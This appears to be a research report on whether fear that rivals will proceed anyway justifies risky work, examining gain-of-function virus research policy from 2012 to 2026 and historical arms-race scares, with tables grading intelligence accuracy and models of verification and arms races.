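Only the voluntary moratorium applied to researchers regardless of who funded them. The American rules governed federal funding, so a scientist with private or foreign money could often continue the research.

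### Who would do it anyway

The claim that another laboratory will get the result if one team stops is the closest to ordinary scientific competition. It is hard to find a prominent scientist on record making this argument for dangerous viruses, but the H5N1 papers seem to support it, since two teams reached similar results at about the same time. But Epstein notes that the US Department of Health and Human Services had funded both projects. A single funder could have prevented both, so their timing is weak evidence of what independent laboratories would have done. A better test would be whether any capable laboratory outside the moratorium and without American funding did the same work in 2012.

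The claim about other countries is mostly made about biotechnology as a whole. A Hoover Institution report on biosecurity warns that a United States that "rides the brakes" on biotechnology will not lead the field, and that adversaries would be more likely to use biological weapons if they thought the country had fallen behind and was unprepared. *Summary of “Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape”*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies a milder version to gain-of-function research, urging balanced rules partly "to maintain US competitiveness". To test this claim, researchers would have to find out whether foreign work grew faster because American work had stopped.

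Fear of a hostile group can lead to restraint, but it can also justify more research on defences. The advisory board at first wanted to withhold details of the H5N1 experiments because it feared that terrorists or other enemies would copy them. But when the government paused funding in 2014, it let agencies exempt work that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security".

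The argument for going ahead requires evidence that a hostile group is trying to make such a virus and could succeed without published research. Cross and Carus report no known use of biological weapons since the anthrax letters of 2001. They quote two other scholars who think that militarily useful weapons need money, facilities and experience that most groups lack. They also think that COVID-19 has probably made a large deliberate release of contagious germs less attractive, because it spread unpredictably around the world and did great political, economic and social damage. This evidence doesn't rule out a secret attempt, but it gives little support for assuming that one will succeed whatever legitimate scientists do.

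In its 2013 framework, the US health department said it would fund gain-of-function experiments on H5N1 only if the resulting virus "could be produced through a natural evolutionary process". Whether that possibility justifies the research depends on how likely the virus is to evolve naturally, how soon, and how much the research would help people prepare for it.

### Whether the work stopped or moved

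If researchers would do the work anyway, restricting it in one place should lead to more of it elsewhere. The work might move abroad, continue with private money or under another name, or resume when the restriction ends.

The 2012 moratorium seems to have delayed the work. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* in February 2013 that the researchers had halted it until that January. By then, three leading flu researchers had called for a restart, writing that the conditions for one "have been met in some countries" and nearly met in others. Nobody appears to have counted what laboratories outside the group did in the meantime. But the group's competing scientists had originally promised to pause for 60 days and did so for a year, which counts against the idea that rival laboratories can never hold back together. It helped that the group was small and included the leaders of both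 H5N1 projects.

The funding pause of 2014 followed accidents at American government laboratories. Staff had shipped live anthrax bacteria that they thought were dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, but they showed that even leading laboratories made serious mistakes. A group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group asked for limits on creating potential pandemic pathogens until somebody had measured the risks and benefits. Another group, Scientists for Science, replied that research on dangerous pathogens "can be performed safely and is essential". Its members included the leaders of both H5N1 studies.

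The pause applied to every federal agency, so researchers could not avoid it by moving a project from one agency to another, but they could still look for private or foreign money. A fair test of whether work moved abroad would compare the paused research with similar research that the pause did not cover.

Suppose American laboratories publish 20 papers a year on the affected experiments and foreign laboratories publish 15. During a pause, the American number falls to 10 and the foreign number rises to 22. Foreign papers on comparable viruses outside the pause grow by 20 per cent in the same period, so foreign laboratories would probably have published about 18 anyway. The other 4 are work that the pause displaced abroad. The pause would have cut American output by 10 papers but world output by only 6.

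No one seems to have published a comparison like this for the 2014 pause. *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape* (Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues, 2023) has the largest count of papers. The CSET team trained software to search about 37 million biomedical records, and experts then checked a sample of 488 of the papers it picked out. The team estimated that researchers had published about 7,000 relevant papers between 2000 and mid-2022. They reported totals for the whole period, not by year, so their figures cannot show whether foreign output rose after 2014.

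The count also covers much more than the research that worries critics. It includes work that weakens pathogens, which was nearly twice as common as work that strengthens them. About 58 per cent of the papers in the sample dealt with pathogens at the second-lowest of four biosafety levels, and only 2 per cent of all the papers involved infecting ferrets. But the team could not count unpublished company research or papers in languages other than English, so it would have missed any shift of work from American universities to companies or to Chinese-language journals.

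Even a yearly count of papers might not reveal a pause in research. *Science, interrupted*, a study of delays in grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), found that the delays reduced research activity but had no detectable effect on the number of papers researchers published each year. A laboratory can keep publishing earlier results for some time after its experiments stop. Funding records and surveys of affected researchers would probably be more useful than publication counts.

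The figure for stopped work is firmer for the 2025 suspension. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), the government suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so few of the people who worried about engineered pandemics had it in mind. Some of the other projects were antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen. Nobody has yet shown whether scientists elsewhere have taken up any of this work.

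Relabelling is even harder to measure, because the official category has changed repeatedly. Since 2012 the US government has regulated "dual-use research of concern", "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential" and now "dangerous gain-of-function research". Each term covers a somewhat different set of experiments. Several of these rules required researchers to say in advance whether an experiment was likely to make a pathogen more dangerous, but Schuerger and colleagues point out that researchers often cannot predict this. A project could therefore fall outside the rules because of an honest guess, careful wording or a changed definition, and outsiders would struggle to tell which.

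### The rules since 2024

In May 2024 the White House extended special reviews to more studies, partly because of concern about American funding for work in Wuhan. Researchers there had altered bat viruses distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The origin of the pandemic is still disputed, but the episode matters for the racing argument either way, because the United States had helped pay for work in the country that Americans most often name as their rival.

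Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised the government's policy as too lax, gave the new rules an A minus, as Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times. He was disappointed that the government would not give the public detailed information about the risky work. Without it, outsiders cannot easily check whether a restriction has changed what laboratories do.

President Trump went much further in a May 2025 executive order. NIH then said in a notice, quoted by the University of Maine, that it would end support for dangerous gain-of-function work by foreign institutions in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight. It suspended all other support for such work until a new policy was ready. Lipsitch cautiously welcomed the order, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported, but other experts thought its vague wording could stop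 useful, low-risk research.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July 2026, sets out the new policy in full. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH's director called it the first "explicit prohibition" on dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy bars agencies from funding research that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven results, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or bringing back an extinct one, if serious harm to society could follow. An independent body must review projects that might fall under this ban. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

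The ban does not cover privately funded research, and stopping that would require an act of Congress. The government also cannot bind foreign laboratories, so it "encourages global cessation" of the work and refuses to fund any life sciences research in countries of concern. Much like Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969, the policy combines unilateral restraint with an appeal to others.

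Critics disagree about whether the ban is too broad or too narrow. Lipsitch said that the ways agencies could apply it "range from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, told the same reporters that the ban's purpose was to discourage all research on infectious disease. Some of the experts in Martonicz's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) feared that the ban would leave the country less ready for future outbreaks.

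Agencies had until mid-November to explain how they would apply the policy, but there was no public sign of this guidance by early December. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirms that the 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued the guidance and set up the review body. In August, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) also proposed separate safety rules for all work with biological hazards.

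The policy could eventually produce some of the missing evidence on displacement. Universities and other institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must report each year any such work they do with other funds. If a banned project reappears at the same university with a private sponsor, the government should find out. The review body may check up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers say their work is not dangerous, which could reveal relabelling. But companies that take no federal money and most foreign laboratories do not have to report. The government will treat reports on privately funded work as confidential business information where appropriate, so historians may have to wait to see them.

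### Whether restraint gives away the lead

Allen Segal, chief strategy officer of the American Society for Microbiology, made a qualified case against the 2026 ban. He told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that it was a step towards getting the rest of the world to meet high American standards. At home, though, he wanted the government to pay for safer facilities and better training "rather than taking the risk of prohibiting research". If the work is going to happen somewhere, it is better done in careful laboratories.

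The CSET figures give this argument some support. Researchers at American institutions contributed to about 53 per cent of the 7,000 papers, and American rules could not have stopped most of the work behind the other 3,300 or so. Chinese institutions contributed to about 21 per cent of the papers, so China has scientists with relevant skills.

But the same figures make it hard to treat foreign work as independent of American work. About two thirds of the papers came from more than one institution, and the most common international partnership was between American and Chinese institutions, so some Chinese papers were also American. When the United States funds a foreign laboratory, trains its staff or shares results with it, an American decision to stop may also slow work abroad. The United States would fall behind only if foreign scientists could replace the American money and expertise and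 chose to do so.

Critics can also reply that few laboratories are able to do the most dangerous work. Cross and Carus cite research suggesting that making biological weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by working alongside others and cannot get from a paper. They reject the assumption that a technology is unstoppable once it has begun to develop, which one scholar they quote calls a "technological imperative". Their point about skill probably applies to difficult virology too.

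The reply has limits, because about a fifth of the papers in the CSET count used older techniques that do not require gene editing, so expensive technology alone is not a reliable barrier. Skill also spreads through publication. The 2013 framework required funded researchers to share their results widely to benefit public health, which makes the work easier for others to repeat. If only a few laboratories can do an experiment today, they have more influence over what happens next than the inevitability premise implies, but by publishing they may make the premise true later.

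The argument about leadership also depends on what the country would lose. Few people would say a nation leads in biotechnology because it has made the most dangerous flu virus. The Hoover report's warning about riding the brakes concerns medicine, agriculture and manufacturing, and a narrow ban would leave nearly all of that alone. A ban that halts tuberculosis research would be a greater loss, and the microbiologists' complaint about this is stronger than the general claim about rivals.

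Work is not necessarily safe because it takes place in a leading country. The 2014 accidents happened at the most prestigious government laboratories in the United States. The Hoover report uses the case of Janet Parker, a medical photographer who in 1978 became the last person to die of smallpox, to show that haste can add to the danger. She worked one floor above a British laboratory that was studying the virus. The laboratory was due to close, which was meant to end dangerous work, but the deadline encouraged its staff to rush their research. Inspectors from the World Health Organization had already told them that conditions were unsafe.

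### Whether nature would do it anyway

Laboratory research neither provokes nor deters the natural evolution of a virus, whereas human rivals respond to what others do. The claim that a virus would evolve anyway can therefore be true regardless of what researchers do. But making the virus first is useful only if the work leads to better vaccines, drugs or monitoring.

Epstein gives the critics' answer in what he calls the "No Blue Sky" principle, which holds that scientists should not build a pathogen that would be very unlikely to arise on its own. Such a virus could cause a pandemic only if it escaped or was stolen from the research programme, so studying it would mainly protect people against a danger that the study had created. On this view, the argument from nature does not justify making such viruses, though it is a good reason to study some others.

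A short calculation shows how much depends on the difference. Let *n* be the yearly chance that nature produces a pandemic virus of the kind under study, *a* the yearly chance that the research releases one, and *b* the share of the harm that the research would prevent in either case. Without the research, the expected harm is proportional to *n*. With it, the expected harm is proportional to (*n* + *a*) × (1 − *b*). The research reduces the total only if:

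*b* > *a* ÷ (*n* + *a*)

If the chance from nature is 1 in 100 and the chance of a release is 1 in 1,000, the research has to prevent more than about 9 per cent of the harm. If the chance from nature is only 1 in 100,000, it has to prevent more than 99 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are very uncertain. Scientists for Science argued that the risks and benefits of such research are difficult to weigh accurately because its results are often unexpected. This unpredictability makes it hard either to dismiss the benefits or to rely on them.

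The 2013 condition was also lenient toward researchers, because a virus that "could" evolve naturally might do so in a year, in ten thousand years, or never. H5N1 was a reasonable candidate, since it was already infecting people and officials feared that it would evolve to spread between them. Even then, a laboratory version would add to the natural threat rather than replace it, and a published account could help a hostile group in a way that a virus circulating among birds would not.

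The government's 2024 policy still required the benefits to justify the risk, but it no longer ruled out pathogens that nature would almost certainly never produce. Epstein considers this a serious omission. Under the 2026 ban, research does not qualify for funding just because the pathogen could plausibly arise in nature. The ban also covers eradicated pathogens, for which the argument that nature might produce them anyway is weakest. Smallpox was no longer circulating when Janet Parker caught it, probably from the laboratory below where she worked.

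## How often the rival threat was real

Historians know roughly what each rival built in the weapons cases, so they can check whether the fears were correct. That isn't possible for virus research, because nobody has counted what other laboratories did while some held back. The weapons cases are few, and most involve the United States and the Soviet Union, so this report adds four shorter cases to widen the sample.

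### Four more cases

In early 1909 the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, told the cabinet that Germany was secretly building dreadnoughts, a powerful new type of battleship, ahead of its published timetable. The Admiralty had expected Germany to have no more than 13 by the spring of 1912, when Britain would have 18. It now feared Germany would have 17, or possibly 21. The public took up the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", and Britain, which had ordered two dreadnoughts the year before, eventually ordered eight.

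Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* shows that much of the evidence was accurate, though the chancellor, David Lloyd George, dismissed it as "contractors' gossip" and many historians have doubted it. The British naval attaché in Berlin confirmed in October 1908 that Germany had assigned contracts for two battleships of the following year's programme. In February 1909 Trevor Dawson, who worked for the arms company Vickers, walked out on the ice beside a Danzig shipyard that had refused to let him in. He saw that work had begun on a battleship whose contract was not due until April. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German navy ministry, admitted in March that he had promised two contracts early, but said it was to get a better price.

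The Admiralty wrongly assumed that the Germans would also finish these ships early. Its intelligence chief thought German yards could complete one in little more than two years, but they still needed 36 to 40 months. His staff knew how well equipped the yards were, but apparently knew little about late deliveries of armour plate or the German navy's cumbersome purchasing system. In the spring of 1912 Germany had only 10 dreadnoughts. Philip Dumas, the previous attaché, later recalled telling London in August 1908 that the Germans were starting early to keep shipyard workers employed during a slump. If he remembered correctly, the Admiralty had heard a harmless explanation before the scare began.

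Germans in turn feared that Britain was about to attack them, according to 1914-1918-online, a scholarly encyclopedia. Arms companies benefited from such fears. A 1912 *Economist* article, reprinted as *What the Armaments Trade Needs*, described an annual panic as part of the industry's success.

In 1943, Germany wrongly suspected that the Allies had nerve agents. On 15 May, Hitler met Otto Ambros, a chemist at I.G. Farben, to discuss poison gas. Hitler thought that only Germany had tabun, a nerve agent that could kill within minutes. Ambros replied that other countries probably knew about it, because the chemistry had appeared in publications and patents, and that they could soon make much more of it than Germany could.

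The Allies did not have tabun. The International Churchill Society (2022) suggests that Ambros noticed a gap in American scientific journals and took it as a sign of secret work on nerve agents. In fact, American censors were holding back papers on the insecticide DDT. The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov had correctly inferred secret work on fission from a similar lack of published papers.

Ambros described the meeting at his trial before the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, where he had good reason to present himself as having helped prevent gas warfare. History News Network's *Did Nazi scientist save Britain from Hitler's deadly gas* reports that Frank Dinan, an American chemist, thinks Ambros exaggerated Allied strength. If Ambros did so on purpose, he may never have held the belief himself. His warning also discouraged Hitler from using a weapon rather than encouraging him to build one, though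 Hitler had other reasons to hesitate, including that Germany had less than half of what its General Staff wanted for most types of gas. Allied intelligence failed to discover the German nerve agents, so Germany did have the monopoly that Ambros told Hitler to doubt.

American analysts made a different kind of error when they misread a real Soviet weapon. In 1964 a satellite photographed a site under construction at Tallinn, in Soviet Estonia. Analysts suspected a defence against missiles, but the site was for the S-200, which was designed to shoot down aircraft. According to *How the S-200 lead Americans to arm ICBMs with MIRV warheads* (2019), a post on the defence blog Alert 5, this mistake led the United States to put several warheads on each missile to overwhelm Soviet defences.

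That account is too simple, because several warheads were also a cheaper way to hit more targets, and the Soviet Union was building missile defences around Moscow. The CIA's *NIE 11-3-65* (1965) estimated that the Soviet Union could defend 20 to 30 areas by 1975. A few years later, a *National Intelligence Estimate* published by the State Department judged that a nationwide defence against the full American missile force was not feasible for the time being. It also judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to convert the Tallinn system to missile defence, though the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency had objected that his colleagues were too confident about this.

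By May 1969 the United States had built or planned enough weapons to overwhelm much larger Soviet missile defences than its analysts by then expected, according to *Col. Wood's Papers on the ABM Study*. The United States went ahead with multiple warheads anyway. The Soviet Union ended up with one missile defence system, around Moscow, which a later estimate described as easy to saturate.

In the last case, Americans feared a Soviet bomber powered by a nuclear reactor, which could have stayed in the air for days. An American aviation magazine reported in December 1958 that the Soviet Union was already flying one, but the aircraft had ordinary jet engines. Soviet engineers did study nuclear propulsion, and in 1961 they flew a bomber that carried a working reactor, but the reactor did not drive the engines. The United States had been working on its own nuclear aircraft since 1946, so the report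 cannot have started that work, though it gave supporters a reason to continue. President Kennedy cancelled the project in 1961, after it had cost about $1 billion.

### The verdicts

The table below grades each side's belief about its rival separately, since one could be right and the other wrong. "Smaller" means that the rival's programme was much smaller or later than people feared.

| Who feared whom | What they feared | What existed | Outcome | How sure historians are |
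|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain about Germany, 1909 | 17 to 21 dreadnoughts by spring 1912 | 10 | Smaller | Very sure |
| Britain and the US about Germany, 1939–44 | An atomic bomb | Research, but no industrial programme | None of the feared kind | Very sure, though they dispute what the scientists wanted |
| The Allies about Germany, 1939–45 | Advanced biological weapons | A little work by the SS, against Hitler's orders | None of the feared kind | Fairly sure |
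| Germany about the Allies, 1943 | Nerve agents | None | None of the feared kind | Very sure, but Ambros may not have believed it |
| Soviet Union about the West, 1942–45 | An atomic bomb | The Manhattan Project | Real and independent | Very sure |
| US about the Soviet Union, 1945–49 | An atomic bomb | A test in 1949, earlier than forecast | Real, but its pace was provoked | Fairly sure |
| US about the Soviet Union, 1949–55 | A hydrogen bomb | Studies from 1948, a superbomb in 1955 | Real and largely independent | Fairly sure, though spies reported early American research |
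| Soviet Union about the US, 1948–52 | A hydrogen bomb | Research from 1942, an all-out effort from 1950 | Real, but its pace was provoked | Fairly sure |
| US about the Soviet Union, 1955–57 | 700–800 heavy bombers | Never more than 150, plus 50 tankers | Smaller | Very sure |
| US about the Soviet Union, 1957–61 | Up to 500 ICBMs by mid-1961 | 4 | Smaller | Very sure |
| Soviet Union about the US, 1957–67 | A large ICBM force | About 1,000 Minuteman missiles | Real, but its pace was provoked | Sure of the number, less sure of the cause |
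| US about the Soviet Union, late 1950s | A nuclear-powered bomber | Research | None of the feared kind | Fairly sure |
| US about the Soviet Union, 1960s | Missile defences in many areas | One system, around Moscow | Smaller | Very sure |
| Soviet Union about the US, before 1969 | Biological weapons | An active programme | Real and independent | Sure that it existed, less sure that it was independent |
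| Soviet Union about the US, after 1969 | A secret biological programme | None | None of the feared kind | Very sure, but not of what Soviet leaders believed |
| US about the Soviet Union, after 1969 | Biological weapons | Biopreparat and military institutes | Real and mostly independent | Fairly sure, though key documents are still secret |

The verdicts on German biological weapons and on Biopreparat are the easiest to dispute. Scientific American's *The Nazis’ Biowarfare Program at Dachau* also concludes that Germany never came close to matching Allied capabilities, but reports that research continued at more than one institute. Biopreparat is an awkward case because American officials underestimated the Soviet programme so badly that few argued for an American one in response.

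American officials disagreed about whether the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb. While the intelligence agencies were forecasting a Soviet bomb for about 1953, President Truman thought the Soviet Union would "never" match the American achievement, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. The table uses official forecasts where they exist.

Soviet fears about the West were right more often than American fears about the Soviet Union. In four of the five Soviet cases, the West had a programme at least as large as the one Soviet officials feared. In only three of the seven American cases was the Soviet programme as large as American officials feared. This is probably mainly because the United States was usually ahead. Soviet officials often had to predict only that the Americans would continue a programme they had already started, whereas American officials had to guess whether the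 Soviet Union would follow. If this pattern holds more widely, the belief that rivals will build a weapon anyway is least reliable for the country in the lead, whose restraint might make the most difference.

### What counts as real

The 16 verdicts give very different totals depending on what counts as a real threat.

| What counts as real | Cases out of 16 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any research on the weapon | 14 | 88% |
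| A serious effort to build it | 11 | 69% |
| A programme at least as large as people feared | 7 | 44% |
| A programme that large which was also independent | 4 | 25% |

A supporter of racing could therefore say that the rival was working on the weapon in almost nine cases out of ten, while an opponent could say of the same cases that the inevitability premise was fully true in only one out of four. The 25 per cent figure is closest to the premise as people usually state it, but it leaves out small programmes that may have been independent, such as the 150 heavy bombers that the Soviet Union might well have built whatever the United States did.

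The totals also depend on how historians divide up the cases. The table has a row for the missile gap but none for the later 1960s, when, as Albert Wohlstetter pointed out, the Soviet Union built more ICBMs than American analysts had forecast. If that period were a separate case, 8 of 17 programmes would be at least as large as forecast. If the row on missile defences covered only the Tallinn system, its verdict would change from "smaller" to "none of the feared kind".

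### Fuller counts

A better estimate would start from a complete list of programmes instead of well-known episodes. Cross and Carus come closest to such a list for biological weapons, using published and unpublished research. They count only about two dozen countries with organised programmes since the beginning of the twentieth century. Seven states had programmes between the world wars. The number active at once peaked at no more than ten in the late 1970s, just after the treaty banning biological weapons took effect.

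The count is evidence against the idea that countries will build any weapon they can. Most never built biological weapons, and Cross and Carus think the main reason is that these had little military use. But they cannot say how often fear of a rival was justified, because they counted programmes rather than beliefs about rivals' programmes, and the motives are mostly unknown. Poland's programme of the 1930s, for instance, may have been a response to suspected Soviet work, or a way to attack an occupying army secretly. Rhodesia and South Africa used biological agents against guerrillas, not to match another state.

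Cross and Carus found that intelligence assessments had both overestimated and underestimated rivals' weapons programmes. They saw no sign that Russia's recent false claims about American biological weapons had led any country to start its own programme.

Miller (2021) examined nearly 200 assessments that American agencies made between 1957 and 1966 of whether foreign countries wanted the bomb. Almost 80 per cent of those he could test were correct. But in 1957 and 1958 the agencies predicted 32 times that a country would seek nuclear weapons and were wrong 18 times, according to figures in Miller's online appendix. Between 1960 and 1966 they made 51 such predictions and were wrong 8 times. Miller thinks they had learned from their mistakes.

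Alex Bollfrass, who compared American, British and German estimates of foreign nuclear programmes, judged the American and British ones even more favourably. He wrote in Good Authority, a politics website, that they were right well over 90 per cent of the time. He also found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. This is consistent with Miller's finding about the 1950s, because Bollfrass described a later period and looked at how far programmes had progressed as well as whether countries wanted the bomb.

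These results count against the view that intelligence agencies usually invent threats. But many of the countries in Miller's data, such as West Germany, Japan and Canada, were American allies rather than rivals. China was the closest to a rival, and 13 of the 15 testable judgements about it were correct. Neither researcher measured whether the foreign programmes would have gone ahead without an American one.

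### Why a percentage would mislead

People remember famous mistakes better than routine correct beliefs. Suppose governments form 100 beliefs about rivals' weapons and 80 are right. Historians then write about 10 of the mistakes but only 4 of the correct beliefs. Readers who judge by those 14 cases will conclude that governments are wrong 71 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 20 per cent.

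The most famous American mistakes about Soviet weapons, the bomber and missile gaps, were overestimates, but they are not typical. Garthoff lists several errors from the 1950s that went in both directions and never became public controversies. American agencies expected too many Soviet submarines, fighter aircraft and aircraft carriers, but too little military spending and uranium-235 production. In August 1950 they also thought the Soviet Union had 25 atomic bombs available, when it had no stockpile of ready weapons. These errors had little influence on policy, so they rarely appear in arguments about arms races.

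Races that never began are harder still to find. If officials feared a rival, investigated and did nothing, they may have left only a few pages in a closed archive. In the 1950s the American agencies wrongly predicted at least twice that Belgium, Italy and Sweden would seek the bomb, but these false alarms are little known because the United States did not start racing in response. Any sample of famous races therefore leaves out many cases in which governments responded calmly, and historians do not know how often the fears in those cases were justified.

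About a fifth of the assessments Miller collected were too vague to test, because the agencies had used words such as "could" or "might". Even a clear, reasonable forecast can turn out wrong. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, gives the example of a general who sees a 70 per cent chance of victory and then loses. The general may have misjudged the battle or been unlucky. Judging which is more likely requires a large set of similar forecasts, to check whether generals who give 70 per cent odds win about 70 per cent of the time.

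*Assessing Estimative Accuracy* (Friedman, 2014) notes that American intelligence agencies investigated notable failures but had never systematically measured how accurate their estimates were. The CIA's *Accuracy of Intel Estimates* complained that senior officials tended to judge all the estimates by the two or three that mattered most to them.

The cases in the table also influenced one another. Fear of a German bomb led to the Manhattan Project, which led to the Soviet crash programme, and the Soviet atomic test then led to the American hydrogen bomb effort. If the Allies had known in 1940 that Germany would not build a bomb, at least four other rows might look different. The analysts' errors were also connected. Latham's *Politicization of Intelligence Reporting* compares American estimates of Soviet nuclear forces with figures that became available after the Cold War. More hawkish presidents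 tended to receive higher estimates relative to the true figures, especially in longer-term forecasts. Latham thinks analysts worried about their careers and leaned towards what the president already believed, though he could not completely rule out the effect of worse relations with Moscow.

Connected cases provide less information than the same number of separate ones. Statisticians use a simple formula to show how much less. If *n* cases have an average correlation of *r* with each other, they are worth about as much as this number of independent cases:

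*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If the correlation between the 16 cases is 0.3, they provide about as much information as 3 independent cases (16 ÷ 5.5). Nobody knows the real correlation, so 0.3 is only an illustration. Even if all 16 were independent and randomly chosen, finding 7 programmes of the feared size would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 20 and 70 per cent.

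## What verification would have changed

A government that suspects a rival can try to find out what the rival is doing, rather than rely on how often such suspicions have been right in the past. Verification means checking what another party is doing, for example with inspections, satellites, data exchanges or sensors. It could have prevented a mistaken race only if a check was possible at the time and decision-makers would have believed the result and acted differently because of it.

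### What a check is worth

The numbers in this illustration are invented. A government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival is building a weapon. Building its own would cost 5. If the rival's programme is real, the weapon brings a benefit of 100, for a net gain of 95. If there is no such programme, the government wastes the 5 and provokes a race that does another 15 of harm, for a loss of 20. Holding back counts as zero in both cases. On average, building without checking is worth:

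0.3 × 95 − 0.7 × 20 = 14.5

Building is the better choice whenever the chance that the rival has a real programme is above 20 ÷ 115, or about 17 per cent. A government that ignored the danger of provoking its rival would build at any chance above 5 per cent.

If the government knew whether the rival programme was real, it would build only when it was, which is worth 0.3 × 95 = 28.5 on average. Building without that knowledge is worth 14.5, so perfect knowledge would add 14. But most checks miss some real programmes and produce some false alarms.

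| Check | Real programmes it catches | False alarms when there is no programme | Chance of a real programme after a reassuring result | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 14.5 |
| Weak | 50% | 30% | 23% | 14.5 |
| Better | 90% | 20% | 5% | 22.85 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0% | 28.5 |

The weak check provides some information, but not enough to change the government's decision. Even after a reassuring result, the chance of a real programme is 23 per cent, which is still above the 17 per cent threshold for building. A reassuring result from the better check lowers the chance to 5 per cent, so the government can hold back.

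Higher stakes make checks less useful. If the benefit of having the weapon against a real rival is 1,000 instead of 100, building is the better choice whenever the chance of a real rival is above about 2 per cent. A reassuring result from the better check still leaves a 5 per cent chance, so the government builds anyway. The people who most fear a rival's weapon therefore need the most reliable evidence before they can safely stop.

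Waiting for the result can also reduce the weapon's benefit. If the delay would cut that benefit from 100 to less than about 69, the government does better to build at once than to wait for the better check. It can often avoid this choice by starting research, which is cheap, and putting off the factories while it looks for evidence.

### How doubt and knowledge affect a race

The example treats the rival's programme as a fact that the government can discover. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) instead models two governments that simultaneously choose whether to arm. Nearly all governments in the model would prefer that neither side arms, but would arm if they expected the other to. A very few would arm regardless, and neither side knows which kind it faces.

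Suppose that 2 governments in 100 would always arm. Another 3 would arm if they saw even a 2 per cent chance that the other side would, which makes 5. A further 6 would arm at a 5 per cent chance, which makes 11. If there are enough nervous governments at each step, the total rises until all of them arm. Baliga and Sjöström prove that under some conditions a race is the only possible outcome, even though each side thinks the other is extremely unlikely to be truly aggressive.

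They also prove that talking can almost eliminate the risk if truly aggressive governments are rare enough. This is surprising, because nothing holds a government to its promises and every government wants its rival to disarm. Talking works because some fairly tough governments care most about matching whatever the other side does. They would rather sound hostile and know what to expect than sound friendly and stay unsure. Because these governments identify themselves by sounding hostile, two governments that both sound friendly can be fairly confident that the other will hold back.

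Talk doesn't reveal which governments are the most aggressive, because those governments also sound friendly. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Hitler, who agreed in 1935 to limit his fleet to 35 per cent of the size of Britain's but did not intend to respect such treaties. Talk can calm two frightened governments, but exposing a dishonest one takes inspections or spies. Even those mainly show what weapons a rival has, and the uncertainty in this model is about the rival's intentions.

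Better information can also make a race more dangerous. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to build a powerful technology that could cause a disaster for both. Each can go faster by taking less care. They compete less if they learn that one is far ahead, but both take less care if they learn that they are almost level. Compared with a race in which each state knows only its own strength, one in which each also knows its rival's is more likely to end in disaster only when a small lead almost guarantees victory and losing is very harmful.

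Emery-Xu and colleagues give a historical example of each effect. They think the United States might not have rushed to build missiles in the late 1950s if it had known how few the Soviet Union had. But when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Americans learned that they had a close rival, and President Eisenhower gave the delayed American satellite project a higher priority.

These examples illustrate the model but do not test it, and the Soviet atomic bomb fits it poorly. Soviet leaders began their crash programme in August 1945 even though they knew they were far behind. In the model only the winner gets the prize, but a second country with an atomic bomb could still hope to deter the first.

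### Inspections that reveal too much

Since arms are expensive, two rivals could both save money by agreeing not to build them and letting inspectors confirm it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom do this because inspectors learn more than whether the host is cheating. An inspector who visits a military base to look for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

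An agreement therefore has to let inspectors see enough to make cheating too risky, but not so much that their own government would gain more by using the information against the host than by keeping the agreement. If, for example, the inspecting side needs an 80 per cent chance of catching a violation, but the host can safely allow only enough access for a 50 per cent chance, no agreement will satisfy both. This problem does not arise if spies or satellites can gather enough information without the host letting inspectors in.

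Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why the great powers limited battleships between the world wars but not armies or air forces. Anyone could see a battleship under construction. Limits on soldiers and aircraft would have required inspectors. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had fallen, which the minister in charge of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard".

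Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein did this to protect himself. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes was also responsible for his personal security, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without also learning about his security. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

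A state may also refuse inspections to keep its enemies unsure of what weapons it has. Baliga and Sjostrom find in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* that a small country that keeps inspectors out has less reason to pay for real weapons. If so, forcing inspections on it could push it to build the weapons it had only hinted at having. Coe and Vaynman reject this explanation for Iraq, but it fits Khrushchev's boasts about his missiles fairly well. On either explanation, a refusal to admit inspectors is weaker evidence of a weapons programme than it seems.

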